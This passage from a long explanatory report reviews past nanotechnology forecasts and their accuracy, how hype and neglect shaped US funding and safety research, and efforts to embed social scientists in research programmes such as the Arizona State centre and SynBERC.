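Yet forecasters can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and overestimate how quickly people will achieve things with it. In the Boston laboratory trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the core tasks. An AI model can improve at mathematics without anybody building a plant, passing a safety review or learning to handle a pipette. Assemblers, algae fuel and laboratory work all depend on slow physical steps. This may explain much of the difference in timing, but a handful of cases can't establish it.

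### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986: assemblers in ten to fifty years | 2036 | Open |
| Drexler, 1993: devices of molecular size | About 2015 | Missed |
| National Science Foundation workshop, 2000: $1 trillion market | 2015 | Met in 2013, on a very broad count |
| Royal Society, 2004: some nanoparticles may be toxic in new ways | None | Right, for some nanotubes |
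| Lux Research, 2004: $2.6 trillion market | 2014 | Almost certainly missed |
| Treder, 2005: molecular manufacturing "almost certainly" | 2020 | Missed |
| Price, mid-2000s: no desktop factories within 15 years | Early 2020s | Right |
| National Research Council, 2006: atomic-scale lithography, if halving continues | About 2046 | Behind schedule |
| Graham and Talent, 2008: terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction more likely than not | End of 2013 | No mass-casualty attack; wording disputable |
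| Rees, in his bet with Pinker: a million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | End of 2020 | Depends on the origin of COVID-19 |
| ExxonMobil and Synthetic Genomics, 2018: ability to make 10,000 barrels of algae fuel a day | 2025 | Missed |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: AI solves 13 percent of MATH problems | June 2022 | Too slow; AI solved 50 percent |

### How the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters predicted the direction of progress better than its timing. Chips kept shrinking and nanomaterials spread through industry, though seldom in the form people had imagined. When President Clinton launched the national programme, he spoke of molecular computers "the size of a teardrop". *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* points out that quantum dots in television screens, the fatty particles in vaccines and better silicon chips arrived instead, and describes the original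 vision as right in direction and wrong in form. That summary is fair, but it sets an easy test, because almost any useful product counts as a success if the direction is stated loosely enough. Nobody yet knows whether the direction was right for assemblers.

Mundane harms were easier to foresee than dramatic ones. Toxicologists already knew how asbestos fibres and soot damage the lungs, workers were already handling nanotubes, and researchers could test nanotubes on mice within months. No comparable experiment can show whether terrorists will attempt an attack. The comparison is also a little unfair to people who warned of rare catastrophes, because decades without one are only weak evidence against the risk.

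Vague deadlines made many forecasts nearly useless. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* predicted molecular nanosystems "after 2015-2020", which any later date would satisfy. MIT Technology Review summarised Drexler's timetable as "a few decades". Such phrases make forecasters hard to prove wrong, and promotion gave some of them a reason to sound confident while staying vague.

We learn more when a confident forecast fails than when a cautious one does. Suppose Treder's "almost certainly" meant 95 percent and a sceptic's estimate was 5 percent. The absence of a factory in 2020 was then 19 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on Treder's (0.95 ÷ 0.05), which is strong evidence about whose judgement to trust. Now suppose the Graham-Talent commission meant 60 percent and its critics would have said 10 percent. Five years without an attack were then only a little over twice as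 likely on the critics' view as on the commission's (0.9 ÷ 0.4), which is too weak to show whether the commission was badly wrong.

### What the record can't tell

These twelve forecasts are not a random sample, so the share that missed is not a reliable estimate of how often such forecasts fail. People remember striking predictions, and enthusiasts are more likely than sceptics to publish a date. A chemist who privately expected assemblers in 2150, or never, had little reason to write an article about it. Successful forecasts are also easy to overlook, because they come to seem obvious.

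Supporters of assemblers can also be selective, quoting the geneticists who wrongly called genetic engineering impossible and leaving out everyone who correctly called something else impossible. The best remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the result. Treder liked the novelist David Brin's idea of a public registry for predictions.

Researchers who have looked for better samples have found few. Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), found little evidence either way. Most forecasts of ten or more years are worded too vaguely to score or don't include probabilities.

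In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one of the more useful samples, a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts grade it in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002). They judged fewer than half of the predictions to be both correct and on time, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communications. Those predictions probably did better because computing had a steady trend to extrapolate. The list still has one of the faults above, since it contains only things Kahn and Wiener expected to happen.

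In *Long-range Subjective-probability Forecasts of Slow-motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and several colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help on some questions, even over decades. But these subjects change slowly and have long histories, and a technology that nobody has demonstrated has no such history.

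### A current estimate

In 2022 Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the most careful recent attempt to forecast when the assembler's successor, "advanced nanotechnology", would arrive. The term covers atomically precise manufacturing and anything else with similar capabilities. He guessed that it had a 4 to 5 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and stressed that the guess was unstable. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a problem profile for people choosing careers, still relies on this figure and offers no newer one.

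Snodin gave a 20 to 70 percent chance that the technology is possible. His median date for its arrival, if it is possible, was 2110. He guessed that it had a 1 to 2 percent chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought that in 35 years people had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed.

These numbers avoid most of the faults in the older forecasts. They have a date and a probability, and they separate whether something will happen from when. Their weakness is that most of the probability comes from AI, where forecasters in 2022 expected slower progress than occurred.

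Suppose Snodin had given transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. An overall chance of 4.5 percent, and 1.5 percent without such AI, would then imply 7.5 percent with it. Keeping those two conditional figures but raising the chance of transformative AI to 90 percent would give an overall estimate of about 7 percent. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about what such AI could do. If it could cut decades of laboratory work to a few years, 7.5 percent would be far too low, and the record of old nanotechnology forecasts would be a poor guide to when the technology would arrive.

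## How hype and neglect changed funding and safety work

Forecasts of assemblers and trillion-dollar markets were mostly inaccurate, but they helped nanotechnology attract public money. They then gave the people who managed that money a reason to avoid assemblers, even though the idea had helped bring the money in.

### What Congress thought it was buying

When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he quoted a question the physicist Richard Feynman had asked in a 1959 talk: what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, the way they wanted? Few people had discussed the talk until Drexler expanded on it in the 1980s, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* Within three months of Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that the same idea could lead to self-replicating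 machines that might destroy the biosphere.

Some legislators held on to the exciting version of nanotechnology. In the House debate on the 2003 nanotechnology act, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, argued in 2004 that without his vision the government would not have invested billions. That overstates his influence, since members also wanted jobs and feared foreign competition, but the speeches show what some of them expected for the money. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, also in The New Atlantis, reported that by the spring of 2005 virtually all of it had gone into "far more mundane nanoscale research".

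The House version of the act had asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version asked only about molecular self-assembly, which manufacturers were already using. A trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had lobbied to remove the original study. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, described the lobbying in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). Alliance leaders told Senator John McCain's staff that the government should concentrate on technologies with fairly clear market prospects in the next 15 years or so. Tinker doubted that a study, with a suggested budget of $5 million, would teach anyone much. He said it would collect Drexler's writings and "a lot of information about things that haven't been done".

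The alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, gave another explanation. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". He also mocked the idea that a cabal had removed the study, although his colleague had already described the approach to McCain's staff.

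Tinker was right that a study on paper could not settle whether assemblers would work, but wrong that it would teach nothing. The National Research Council's committee later wrote a single chapter on the subject, in which it told Congress which kinds of evidence were missing.

### Drexler's account of the 2006 review

That committee held a workshop in February 2005 at which both supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing spoke. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Oxford, later took notes on Drexler's account of the review in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Drexler described widespread hostility, especially from leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington. He said there was pressure first to prevent the study and then to reach a negative conclusion. He also said that the committee's recommendation to fund further research received little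 attention, and that someone had removed it from the executive summary.

In the full chapter, the National Research Council recommended research funding for investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations. In the summary, it called such experiments "appropriate" but left out the recommendation to fund them. None of the summary's six formal recommendations concerns molecular manufacturing.

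So the advice was weaker in the pages that busy officials read than in the full report. It is much less certain that anybody weakened it under pressure. Authors cut much of a long report when they summarise it, and Drexler, who had a strong interest in the outcome, named nobody. The editors of The New Atlantis, who wanted a serious study, praised the committee for "thoughtfully engaging" with the subject at the workshop. If officials pressed for a negative verdict, they failed to get one. The best evidence of organised opposition is Tinker's account, which concerns the act and not the committee.

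### Whether anyone funded the experiments

Several funders eventually paid for experiments of the kind the committee wanted, but they did so late and on a small scale.

In 2008 a consortium led by Zyvex Labs, a Texas company, received $9.7 million from the state and from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Kurzweil Library's *Atomically Precise Manufacturing Consortium Receives Award from Texas' ETF and DARPA* (2008) says the money was for making precise silicon structures with a microscope tip. In 2010 the national initiative spent $9.7 million in less than two days. Moriarty's attempt to test Freitas and Merkle's ideas also began in 2008, with funding from a British research council.

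About a decade after the review, the US Department of Energy came closest to following the committee's advice. Its call for proposals covered atomically precise manufacturing, including tools that build by positional assembly, according to InterNano, a nanomanufacturing information service. Zyvex Labs called this the first time an American agency had offered money explicitly to develop the technology. The department chose five coordinated projects. Zyvex's *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (2019) describes one that ran from April 2018 to March 2021 and aimed to place single atoms of other elements in silicon to within 0.4 nanometres. Such placement would be useful for quantum devices, but it is far from building machine parts in three dimensions.

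Supporters tried to organise the field themselves. In 2007 the Foresight Institute, Sun Microsystems and others sponsored a technical roadmap, working with several national laboratories. Drexler told Beckstead that the roadmap had little visible effect, perhaps because it lacked influential participants and its recommendations were too diffuse, so Washington politics cannot fully explain the result.

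### The grey goo scare

In November 2002 Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a novel in which a company loses control of a swarm of tiny machines that reproduce, learn and hunt people. At the end of April 2003 the Prince of Wales raised concerns about nanotechnology, and British tabloids put grey goo on their front pages. *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003), by ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that had been warning about the technology, describes how quickly the headlines spread.

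Scientists ridiculed the scenario. spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003) reports that Mark Welland, a professor of nanotechnology at Cambridge, called it "about as viable as time travel", and that Drexler complained that nanotechnology had become "more a marketing term than a field". In 2004 the Prince wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe in the scenario. By then he was worried about a disaster like thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. This concern about products was much closer to what toxicologists were asking.

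The scare seems to have made little impression on the public. Ryan (2004), who served on the Royal Society's working group, reported in *Nanotechnology* that less than 30 percent of people in a British survey in early 2004 had heard of nanotechnology, and far fewer knew what it was. Among those who could offer a definition, 68 percent expected it to improve life and only 4 percent expected it to make life worse. When the House of Commons debated nanotechnology that year, seven members contributed. Without a matching survey from before the headlines, nobody can say how many minds they changed, but most people had not heard of nanotechnology and so could hardly have been afraid of it.

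Nanotechnology did not provoke a revolt like the one against genetically modified food. Even Greenpeace had not clearly opposed nanotechnology by early 2007, according to *Can nanotechnology really be green?* (2007), an essay in *Nature Nanotechnology*.

Firms and officials reacted more strongly than the public did. President Obama's science advisers wrote in 2010 that some industries had "shied away from nanotechnology" because they feared consumers would reject it over speculative concerns. The advisers favoured the technology and gave no figures, but a company can cancel a product because it fears a boycott, even if none occurs.

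### How much money went to safety

The US initiative's spending on health and environmental safety rose for several years and later fell. The figures below for years up to 2014 come largely from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), and the later ones from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

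| Fiscal year | Whole initiative ($ million) | Safety ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 1,350 | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 109.9 | 5.9% |
| 2014, requested | 1,702 | 121.1 | 7.1% |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | 2,122 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, requested | 1,449 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The last three rows count "responsible development", which also includes ethical and social questions, so the share for safety alone may be even lower. The institute that studies hazards to workers spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, and the 2026 request included no nanotechnology money for it.

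In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense called for at least $100 million a year for safety research, and other critics called for a tenth of the whole nanotechnology budget. Safety spending had passed $100 million by 2012, but it didn't come near a tenth of the budget in any year in the table. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* gives nearly $650 million for safety research since 2005, against almost $18 billion for everything since 2001. This puts the safety share at about 3.6 percent, a slight underestimate because the larger total covers four more years.

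Even these amounts may overstate what the government spent on safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Research Council reviewed the official safety strategy in 2009 and found that much less money specifically addressed safety than the initiative had claimed. A project on how particles behave in water, for instance, might help toxicologists without being designed to answer any question about harm.

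However, a fixed share is a crude target. The president's advisers called the idea "misguided" because it might take money from useful research on both applications and risks. The right amount depends on how many materials are in use and how little is known about them, neither of which grows in proportion to spending on quantum computers. A better test is whether regulators got the answers they needed. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that, despite larger budgets, regulators still lacked the information to make informed decisions. The critics were therefore right that the work was inadequate, but a 10 percent share might not have fixed it.

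### Four effects of the hype

Promotion made the talk about risk more extreme. A machine that could copy itself and build almost anything would make its owners rich, but the same abilities would make it terrifying if it escaped. Crichton needed to add very little to this idea for his novel. Drexler protested in a letter to a scientific journal that the grey goo stories were popular fantasies, based on ideas of his that had become obsolete within a few years. He was entitled to correct the record, but readers remembered that he had also written the passage about replicators outweighing the Earth.

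Embarrassment made serious study harder. Modzelewski's insults and the lobbying over the act are good evidence that some promoters wanted assemblers off the agenda. Roco, who led the national programme, was milder. He told Times Higher Education, in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, that it was premature to discuss speculative risks in a field that was still exploratory. It is much harder to tell how many experiments never took place because scientists feared looking foolish. Policy research on the subject is scarce, and 80,000 Hours still calls work on the risks of atomically precise manufacturing extremely neglected.

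Relabelling made it hard to tell how much nanotechnology funding was new. The initiative's budget is the sum of what each agency chooses to report as nanotechnology. The National Research Council found in 2006 that agencies reported inconsistently and that there had been little new research funding in the preceding few years. Some of the apparent boom was probably existing chemistry and materials science under a new name. Manufacturers now sell quantum-dot televisions and RNA vaccines without mentioning "nano", which makes the field look less successful than it was.

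A shared label also affects safety work. A Greenpeace campaigner thought the "ology" in nanotechnology had delayed safety work by about ten years. The complaint makes sense if it means that people argued about nanotechnology as a whole when they should have been testing particular particles. Ten years also passed between the Royal Society's warning about nanotubes and the World Health Organization's classification of one type as a possible carcinogen. But toxicologists needed part of that time for animal experiments, which would have been just as slow under any other name. The campaigner's estimate is an informed guess, and no one has measured the delay.

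The most doubtful of these effects is that the scare drew attention away from present harms. ETC Group accused the industry of using talk of nanobots to make its critics look paranoid, so that worries about real particles also sounded like science fiction. That may well have happened in some arguments, but the British government commissioned the Royal Society's inquiry within weeks of the grey goo headlines. The campaigner Jim Thomas believed the science minister wanted to "park" the controversy by having experts declare the technology safe. But the report took nanoparticles seriously and asked for tighter regulation, and Thomas welcomed it in *Nanotech report raises red flags* (2004). In Britain, then, the fear of nanobots probably brought forward a study of real materials. American safety spending also rose in the years after the scare, though other pressures could explain that.

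### Neglected or infeasible?

The lack of an assembler in 2026 is consistent with what both Drexler's supporters and their opponents believe. His supporters can say that nobody has built one because hardly anyone was paid to try, and their opponents can reply that funding was scarce because competent scientists saw that the attempt would fail.

The absence of assemblers is only weak evidence that they are infeasible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that assemblers are feasible. If they are feasible but almost nobody works on them, the chance that none exists after forty years might be 98 percent. If they are infeasible, the chance is 100 percent. Seeing no assembler then lowers the observer's probability of feasibility from 50 to 49.5 percent. No government spent a billion dollars a year on the problem for decades. If governments had, and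 the effort gave a feasible assembler an even chance of appearing, failure would have lowered the probability from 50 to 33 percent.

The history of the first steps offers some evidence of neglect. The 2006 committee noted that researchers at Illinois had learned in the 1990s to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, and that an Australian project had used the method in 2004 to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites. Cowie and colleagues prepared their silicon in much the same way before delivering carbon to it in 2026. They also needed specially designed molecules and a new kind of microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the microscope and has sixty authors, all from CBN Nano Technologies. A team of that size working in 2006 would probably have made the first carbon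 deliveries years earlier.

Embarrassment in Washington is a less convincing explanation for neglect in other countries. By 2006 Japan and the European Union were each spending about as much on nanotechnology as the United States, and neither had to please the NanoBusiness Alliance. Yet the Royal Society had found no interest in assemblers among mainstream scientists. Researchers in several countries seem to have had their own doubts. Those doubts are evidence against the feasibility of assemblers, but weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the researchers may have relied on Smalley's claim about chemistry, which experiments have since refuted.

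Some of the science Drexler's plan needed was funded even though the label was neglected. His 1986 plan began with designing proteins that fold predictably. Biochemists pursued that goal with ordinary research grants, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for achieving it. Designed proteins have not yet led to assemblers, perhaps because nobody has tried hard enough to take the next step, or perhaps because the plan fails there.

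Drexler made a claim in 2014 that could help to decide the matter. He told Beckstead that, with a well-funded and well-focused programme, it would be hard to rule out atomically precise manufacturing within ten years. Because he said only that it would be hard to rule out, a failed programme would not refute him, but it would still teach a great deal. Four kinds of result would be especially informative:

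- **What happens when effort increases.** If a new team soon succeeds at a step that nobody had seriously attempted, neglect becomes the better explanation. If several well-funded teams meet the same obstacle with different tools and surfaces, infeasibility does.
- **The causes of errors.** In 9 of 351 attempts, Cowie and colleagues' tool took a hydrogen atom from the chip when it should have delivered carbon. They suggest that the tool may have bent, that the aim may have been off, or that the hydrogen may have tunnelled, which means passing through an energy barrier it could not climb. Engineers can make a stiffer tool or a steadier microscope. Tunnelling follows from quantum mechanics, so they would have to design around it.
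- **Performance in warmer conditions.** Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and in all 100 attempts at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If reliability collapsed as the machine approached room temperature, Jones's warning about molecular shaking would look much stronger.
- **A serious attempt on diamond.** Moriarty's small group struggled with diamond and a large company succeeded with silicon, so the difference could be due to the effort or to the surface. A large team working on diamond would separate the two.

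The results so far suggest that neglect delayed the first steps. They provide almost no evidence about the later steps, such as making a machine that reloads its own tools or builds another machine, because no team has got far enough to attempt them.

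## Placing assessment inside research programmes

Most of the people who assessed assemblers and synthetic biology worked outside the laboratory. They read papers, heard witnesses and reported to a government. In the 2003 nanotechnology act, Congress asked for research on societal concerns and for regular public input. More ambitiously, it also wanted the large nanotechnology centres to study the social effects of their field, and it wanted work on societal, ethical and environmental concerns integrated with nanotechnology research itself "insofar as possible". Viseu, a social scientist who took one of the resulting jobs, points out that Congress did not explain how to do this or who would pay.

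### The Arizona State centre

The National Science Foundation asked for proposals in 2004, planning to fund one national centre at about $13 million. It instead split the award, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. With half the money it had asked for, the Arizona team dropped two of its four research themes, according to its director, Guston. One of them was environmental health and safety, on which regulators badly needed answers. The Santa Barbara centre gave more attention to risk.

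The foundation later renewed the Arizona grant for $6.5 million (Davies 2011, *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*), and the centre ran until August 2016. According to a workshop summary from the NNI, the national nanotechnology programme, the two centres cost more than $23 million. The programme was spending over $1 billion a year, so the centres received at most about 0.2 percent of its money.

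The Arizona centre's method was real-time technology assessment, which Guston and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz had proposed in 2002. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) traces the method's origins. In the 1960s, assessors were outside experts who estimated a technology's likely effects for policymakers. In the 1980s, a Dutch government office began building assessment into the design of technologies. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to place it within the research itself, so that scientists could adjust their work as they went. This was meant to ease the Collingridge dilemma, since nobody would need to know a technology's distant effects in advance if someone was there to ask questions each time a choice came up.

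The centre divided the work into four programmes:

1. One group tracked publications and patents to see where the field was heading.
2. Another surveyed the public and scientists about their opinions and values.
3. A third wrote scenarios and organised public deliberation about them.
4. The last placed social scientists in laboratories and studied whether the researchers changed what they did.

The centre used all of these together in a project on nanotechnology and the brain. Its staff found out which topics interested scientists most, wrote scenarios about them, asked citizens what they thought, and formed lasting partnerships with researchers. Guston argued that the parts depend on each other. A citizens' panel needs scenarios to discuss, for example, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what the public values. The drawback is that combining them requires a large, long-term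 grant.

### NanoFutures

Most nanotechnology products on sale in the 2000s showed little sign of the revolution that justified the investment. The centre therefore wrote short fictional scenes, called NanoFutures, to give people something concrete to argue about. Its writers drew on the scientific and professional literature, and researchers in the relevant field corrected technical mistakes. The centre distributed the scenes to classes and other groups. By 2010 it had finished a set on human enhancement and was working on another about energy.

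Removing mistakes makes a scene possible, but not necessarily likely. The centre's staff noticed this problem and found that nobody had worked out what makes a scenario "plausible". They held an international workshop on the question in November 2009.

Guston describes the scenes as a way to start discussion early, and he names no laboratory that changed course because of them. The centre's scenario workshops came closer to real decisions because the researchers who would make them took part. One workshop led the diagnostics laboratory to change its focus. Guston says only that another gave "important strategic guidance" to an energy group that was about to enter a major competition to make liquid fuel from sunlight.

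In 2011, when the centre had been running for almost six years, it invited people from business, law and policy to discuss its work. They thought a horizon of 10 to 25 years often best balanced imagination and realism. Davies reports that they also wanted more research on whether such exercises affect decisions at all.

### The citizens' forum of 2008

The National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in spring 2008, was the first large public deliberation on a scientific topic in the United States, according to Participedia, a website that catalogues such projects. The centre based it on the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of ordinary citizens studies a technical question and writes a joint report. The centre recruited 74 people in six places across the country to discuss using nanotechnology for human enhancement.

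The participants first answered a questionnaire and received a background document that the organisers had vetted. They then deliberated face to face and online. Each local group wrote a report, and everyone answered a second questionnaire. Many were uneasy about enhancing healthy people but hopeful about new treatments for the sick.

Seventy-four people are too few to measure national opinion, since even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The forum was a better test of whether ordinary people can discuss an unfamiliar technology thoughtfully, and the organisers concluded that they can. Guston accepted that critics had reasonable concerns about the quality of the online sessions and how much time the process took.

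A more serious weakness was that no decision depended on the result. Guston wrote that the centre's job was to show that such a forum could work, and asked who would now hold one "with the goal of directly influencing policy". Three years later, Jason Gallo of the Science and Technology Policy Institute told the centre's workshop that public opinion had so far had little effect on federal nanotechnology policy.

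### Social scientists at the bench

Erik Fisher, a social scientist at the Arizona centre, had earlier spent 33 months studying a laboratory while discussing its decisions with the people who worked there. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project tested whether others could do the same with less time and effort. According to the project's annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), ten doctoral students from nine universities each studied two similar laboratories in different places, making 20 studies. Several other young researchers contributed their own studies.

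A student would join a laboratory and repeat three steps:

1. Watch how the researchers made choices in their daily work.
2. Take a researcher through a current decision, asking which considerations mattered and what else the researcher could do.
3. Report these observations back to the laboratory, and keep watching to see whether anything changed.

Many scientists at first denied that they had any choices to discuss. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." A researcher in the same study later said, "I guess this really is a decision!" while doing an exercise.

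Fisher and Guston report several changes in what laboratories did:

- After a student gave a talk that questioned safety habits, several people began wearing lab coats again.
- A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He had found none after the wet part of the cycle, and after discussing the problem with a student he tested the dry part, which was much more revealing.
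- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
- A researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous.

The last case is the most convincing. The researcher had just called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the public's possible concerns, so he was not trying to please his visitor. His colleagues could not settle whether the material was hazardous, which revealed a gap in the rules that officials might have missed from a distance. The detergent case is weaker, because a scientist whose wet tests keep finding nothing has good reason to try something else anyway.

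This evidence doesn't show how often such changes would have happened without a visitor, because each student worked in both of the laboratories they compared. The students also had an interest in finding an effect. A year and a half later, one director said that some of the changes had "stuck", but only those connected with what the researcher already wanted to achieve.

Companies may need less of this help. At the 2011 workshop, Celia Merzbacher of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research group, said, based on a quick check with colleagues, that firms already did many such things informally. Other participants doubted that every firm did so, and did not know whether the method would work across a whole company.

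### Why "human practices" broke down at SynBERC

The National Science Foundation also paid for the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, a group of universities that wanted to make biology into an engineering discipline. In late 2006 the centre made "human practices" one of its main research programmes. According to *SynBERC:Human Practice*, a page on the biologists' site OpenWetWare, Kenneth Oye of MIT led studies of intellectual property, security, and environmental and health risks, while Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led the work on ethics.

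Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted to improve on the Human Genome Project, which had funded studies of its ethical, legal and social implications since the late 1980s. Those studies took place "downstream" of the laboratory and separately from it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a review of their book. Scholars could comment on the results of research but had little influence on how it was organised. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett proposed that anthropologists and biologists work together on shared problems, which they thought would require more than advice or oversight.

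Rabinow and Bennett admitted in 2012 that their effort at SynBERC had not worked. According to Viseu's summary of their explanation, the biologists were mostly indifferent, so no productive argument took place. Both the biologists and the funders expected conventional ethics, in which a specialist comments on other people's plans. Rabinow and Bennett were also the only participants who depended on SynBERC for all their money, so they had little power to insist on anything else.

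Accounts differ on how the arrangement ended. Viseu says that SynBERC dismissed Rabinow. Rabinow told a reporter that he had resigned because the scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to society. The news story linked his departure to complaints that SynBERC was doing too little to prevent a biological disaster. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, reposted the story as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). Most of this comes from Rabinow's side. A biologist might answer that a new theory of collaboration gave a laboratory little to act on.

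SynBERC kept a programme on the subject but gave it a more practical aim. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC* (Palmer and Endy, 2013) describes its purpose as evaluating and guiding "best practices and policies". Drew Endy, a bioengineer, was now helping to shape the work. The student competition iGEM adopted the programme's original name for its own work on the social side of biology (iGEM, *Human Practices/History*, 2017). Interest in the model also continued, and Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019) answered a call for ideas from the National Science Foundation with a memo on how to set up such programmes, *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*.

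### One social scientist among thirty engineers

Viseu had a similar experience at Cornell University's nanofabrication facility, where she worked for three years in the mid-2000s. The facility had about 30 full-time staff and equipment worth more than $100 million. Its director told her that ethics was a small part of the budget, and "that's why there's only one of you".

She spent three nights in the cleanroom learning to make tiny structures, hoping to understand the work and earn her colleagues' trust. The director was delighted and planned to list the visit as public outreach in the annual review. The facility considered her most important product to be an online database of publications on social issues. She thought it duplicated other people's work, but reviewers could easily count its entries.

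Viseu had little influence on decisions, even when her requests were modest. When the staff were planning safety videos for users of the machines, she suggested asking them what they found difficult. After an awkward silence, the manager said they could perhaps talk to the "accommodating" users, who were the least likely to have had problems. Viseu concluded that such posts are "designed to fail". She is describing her own job, which might have been better under a more sympathetic director, but others in similar posts told her much the same.

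Fisher's students had their own funding and would soon leave, which gave them more independence than Viseu and Rabinow had. They also asked for less, since helping chemists think through their next experiment is much easier than changing how an institution works. The students' better results may owe as much to these modest aims as to their independence.

### What the evaluations show

The Arizona centre produced a great deal. The publications and patents section of CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012) takes up about a hundred pages. The centre also trained students, ran monthly science cafés that drew 40 to 50 people, and helped write material for more than 300 science museums.

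*Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) examines the centre's influence on other scholars. It covers 1,760 publications on the social side of nanotechnology, dated from 1990 to March 2013. The centre's papers made up just over 10 percent of these and received 14 percent of the citations. Its senior members were central to the co-author network. About 35 percent of the citations to its articles came from papers in the physical and biological sciences, which is good evidence that scientists had at least noticed the work.

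All four evaluators had links to the centre, which also paid for the study. They did not exclude self-citations by the centre's members. They acknowledged that they could not show that the centre had caused the network to form, and that most authors in the field still worked outside any close group.

The evaluators also drew on a survey of all 798 people in the centre's records, and a little over half replied. Participants said the centre's concepts had influenced them more than its methods. In a follow-up interview, an environmental scientist described research that traced nanoparticles to particular consumer products. The team had chosen to name products that children were likely to eat, because this would matter to the public. The scientist was not sure the centre deserved the credit, and the resulting paper did not cite it. Citation counts can therefore miss real influence, and they can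 also include references made only out of politeness.

Outputs such as publications and training show that people worked hard, but Congress wanted research to change and the public to be better off as a result. There is much less evidence that research changed, and much less still that the public benefited from the change.

| Work | Outputs | Changes in research or practice | Changes for the public |
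|---|---|---|---|
| NanoFutures | Scenes for discussion | None reported | None reported |
| Scenario workshops | Three workshops | One laboratory changed its focus | None reported |
| Citizens' forum | Reports from six local groups | None reported | None reported |
| Fisher's laboratory project | 20 studies, more than 30 publications | Small changes in several laboratories, some of them lasting | One laboratory's nanomaterials kept out of ordinary waste |
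| Human practices at SynBERC | Publications, and a name that iGEM adopted | The intended collaboration failed | None reported |

The last column is a harsh test, because benefits to the public may take decades to appear and have many causes, and a centre with a little over $1 million a year could hardly transform an industry. The case for embedded assessment therefore depends on the column before it, where most of the evidence is a handful of anecdotes from people who ran the projects.

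A funder could get better evidence cheaply by finding 40 laboratories willing to host a social scientist, choosing 20 at random to go first, and having someone who does not know which went first record the changes in all 40. If 10 of the first group improved a safety practice within a year, compared with 4 of those still waiting, the result would be only suggestive, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. It would still establish much more than twenty studies with no comparison group can.

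### Does anticipation create an illusion of control?

Nordmann, who had attacked speculative ethics in 2007, later criticised anticipatory governance too. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he agrees that people should prepare for trouble but denies that this requires any knowledge of the future. Firefighters rehearse for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant, and learner drivers are taught that a child may follow a ball into the road. Both are preparing for events that can happen in the world as it is, because similar things have happened before.

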